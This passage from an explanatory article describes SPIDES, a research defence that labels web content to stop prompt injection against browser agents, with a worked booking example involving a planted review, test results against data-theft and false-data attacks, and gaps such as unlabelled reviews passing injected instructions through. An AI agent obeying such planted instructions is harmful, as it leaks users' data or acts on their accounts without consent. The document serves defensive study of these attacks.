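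The user keeps a list of sites whose operators they trust to supply these labels, and SPIDES assumes that the user has accounts only on those sites. SPIDES treats everything from other sites as untrusted and public.

SPIDES also labels the agent's own input. A task starts as trusted, with no limit on who may read the information in it. If a piece of a page would make either label stricter, SPIDES replaces it with a placeholder such as [var_2]. The agent can then do one of three things:

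- It can pass some hidden values along unseen, for instance by placing the phone number in a form.
- It can have a second model, which has no power to act, read the hidden text. The answer stays hidden from the agent but can go to the user.
- It can ask to see the text. Its own input then takes on the stricter labels for the rest of the task.

Two tests decide what the agent may do without asking:

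- **Trusted action:** no untrusted content has entered the agent's input or the data it is sending.
- **Permitted flow:** the destination is in R(data) ∩ R(agent), where R(data) is the set of permitted readers of the data and R(agent) is the set for everything the agent has seen.

On a trusted site, clicking, submitting a form or opening a page must pass the first test, because the action might use the user's account. Filling in a field without submitting it needs to pass only one of the two tests, as does any action on an untrusted site. If an action doesn't pass, SPIDES asks the user.

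Suppose the calendar, the profile site and the restaurant's site are all on the trusted list, and the user has already chosen the restaurant. The dinner booking then runs as follows:

1. The agent opens the calendar and asks to see which evenings are free. Its input is still trusted, but only the user and the calendar may now read what is in it. The titles of other people's invitations stay hidden.
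2. It types 9 October into the restaurant's form. The restaurant isn't a permitted reader of calendar data, but nothing untrusted has influenced the agent, so the entry passes the first test.
3. It places the phone number in the form without seeing it. This passes for the same reason.
4. It presses "Reserve". The planted review has stayed behind a placeholder throughout, so this passes too.

SPIDES needs no approvals here, while SOPGuard needs two, and the agent never reads the attacker's instruction. SPIDES wouldn't detect that the agent had picked the wrong Friday, so a product should still ask for confirmation before the last step.

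If the agent reads the reviews itself, however, its input becomes untrusted, and it then needs approval to enter the date, enter the phone number and press "Reserve". The user can avoid these approvals by first having the agent report on the reviews, then choosing a restaurant and naming it in a new request. A false review could still mislead the user, since SPIDES protects accounts and data but not the quality of a recommendation.

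SPIDES helps much less with a small restaurant that isn't on the trusted list. The agent has to reveal the page's text to use the form, which makes the agent's input untrusted. If the agent has also looked at the calendar, every later click and entry on that page needs approval.

### What SPIDES cost in tests

Zverev and colleagues built 28 linked websites, including a shop, a social network and a search engine, and labelled every element. They wrote 56 ordinary tasks, 22 of which required moving data between sites, and 56 attacks. Half of the attacks were designed to steal data and half to trigger an unauthorised action.

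Whenever a planted instruction reached the model that controlled the agent, the test software replaced the model's choice with the attacker's steps. This worst case tested the rules rather than the model's resistance, so the attack figures below are much higher than a user would face in practice. They combine the published results for planted instructions and for false data, and the completion figures likewise combine two types of task.

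| Model | Tasks completed with no defence (%) | With SOPGuard (%) | With SPIDES (%) | Attacks that succeeded with no defence (%) | With SOPGuard (%) | With SPIDES (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 91.1 | 93.2 | 86.1 | 95.7 | 57.9 | 0 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 88.2 | 85.7 | 77.2 | 95.0 | 58.2 | 0 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 88.9 | 90.0 | 82.2 | 92.5 | 73.2 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 68.9 | 66.1 | 69.3 | 71.8 | 65.7 | 0 |
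| Claude Opus 5.5 | 58.2 | 58.2 | 67.1 | 57.5 | 53.2 | 0 |

SPIDES lowered the first three models' task completion rates by between 5 and 11 percentage points. Opus 5.5 completed more tasks with SPIDES because Anthropic's own safety filters stopped some runs when the model saw login details or phishing messages, and SPIDES hid some of that material from the model.

The researchers also tested UCM, an earlier defence that hides untrusted text but lets a second model pass short values, such as numbers, back to the agent. UCM stopped every planted instruction. But when the attacker supplied false data instead, 43 to 63 per cent of attacks succeeded, depending on the model. Only six attacks were of this kind, so the percentages are rough. They still suggest that a defence has to hide untrusted data and also track what it influences.

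SPIDES required an average of 1.84 approvals per completed task, compared with 0.22 for SOPGuard, which required fewer because it checks less. When the researchers made every defence require enough approvals to give the same protection, SPIDES completed more tasks than SOPGuard or UCM at every approval limit up to eight. SPIDES also roughly doubled the estimated cost of running the models, from $0.17–$0.66 to $0.37–$1.42 per task.

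The zeros depend on a perfect user, who approves every legitimate request and refuses every harmful one. SPIDES can't protect someone who approves a harmful request. In the false-data attacks, another AI model acted as the user and judged whether the attacker's data had influenced the action.

### What would have to change for wider use

SPIDES is a research system with public code. It reads page text, not screenshots, so it doesn't cover agents like UI-TARS. It always blocks tools that run arbitrary code in the browser, because it can't predict what the code will do. OpenAI recommends that kind of tool for GPT-6 Astra, so a developer using Astra with SPIDES would have to give up this faster method.

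SPIDES's labels also can't distinguish between some destinations within a site. They can allow the restaurant's site to receive a phone number, but they can't tell its private booking form from its public review box. The agent needs approval to submit either one if it has read something untrusted, but otherwise SPIDES won't catch an ordinary mistake that puts the number in the review box.

The largest obstacle is that websites have to supply the labels. Zverev and colleagues argue that this resembles the accessibility information many sites already provide. But sites often provide that information badly, and a missing security label does more harm than an unlabelled button. When a review on a trusted site lacks a security label, SPIDES treats it as trusted and passes any instruction in it directly to the agent. On a trusted calendar site with no labels, SPIDES would also treat the user's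 appointments as public.
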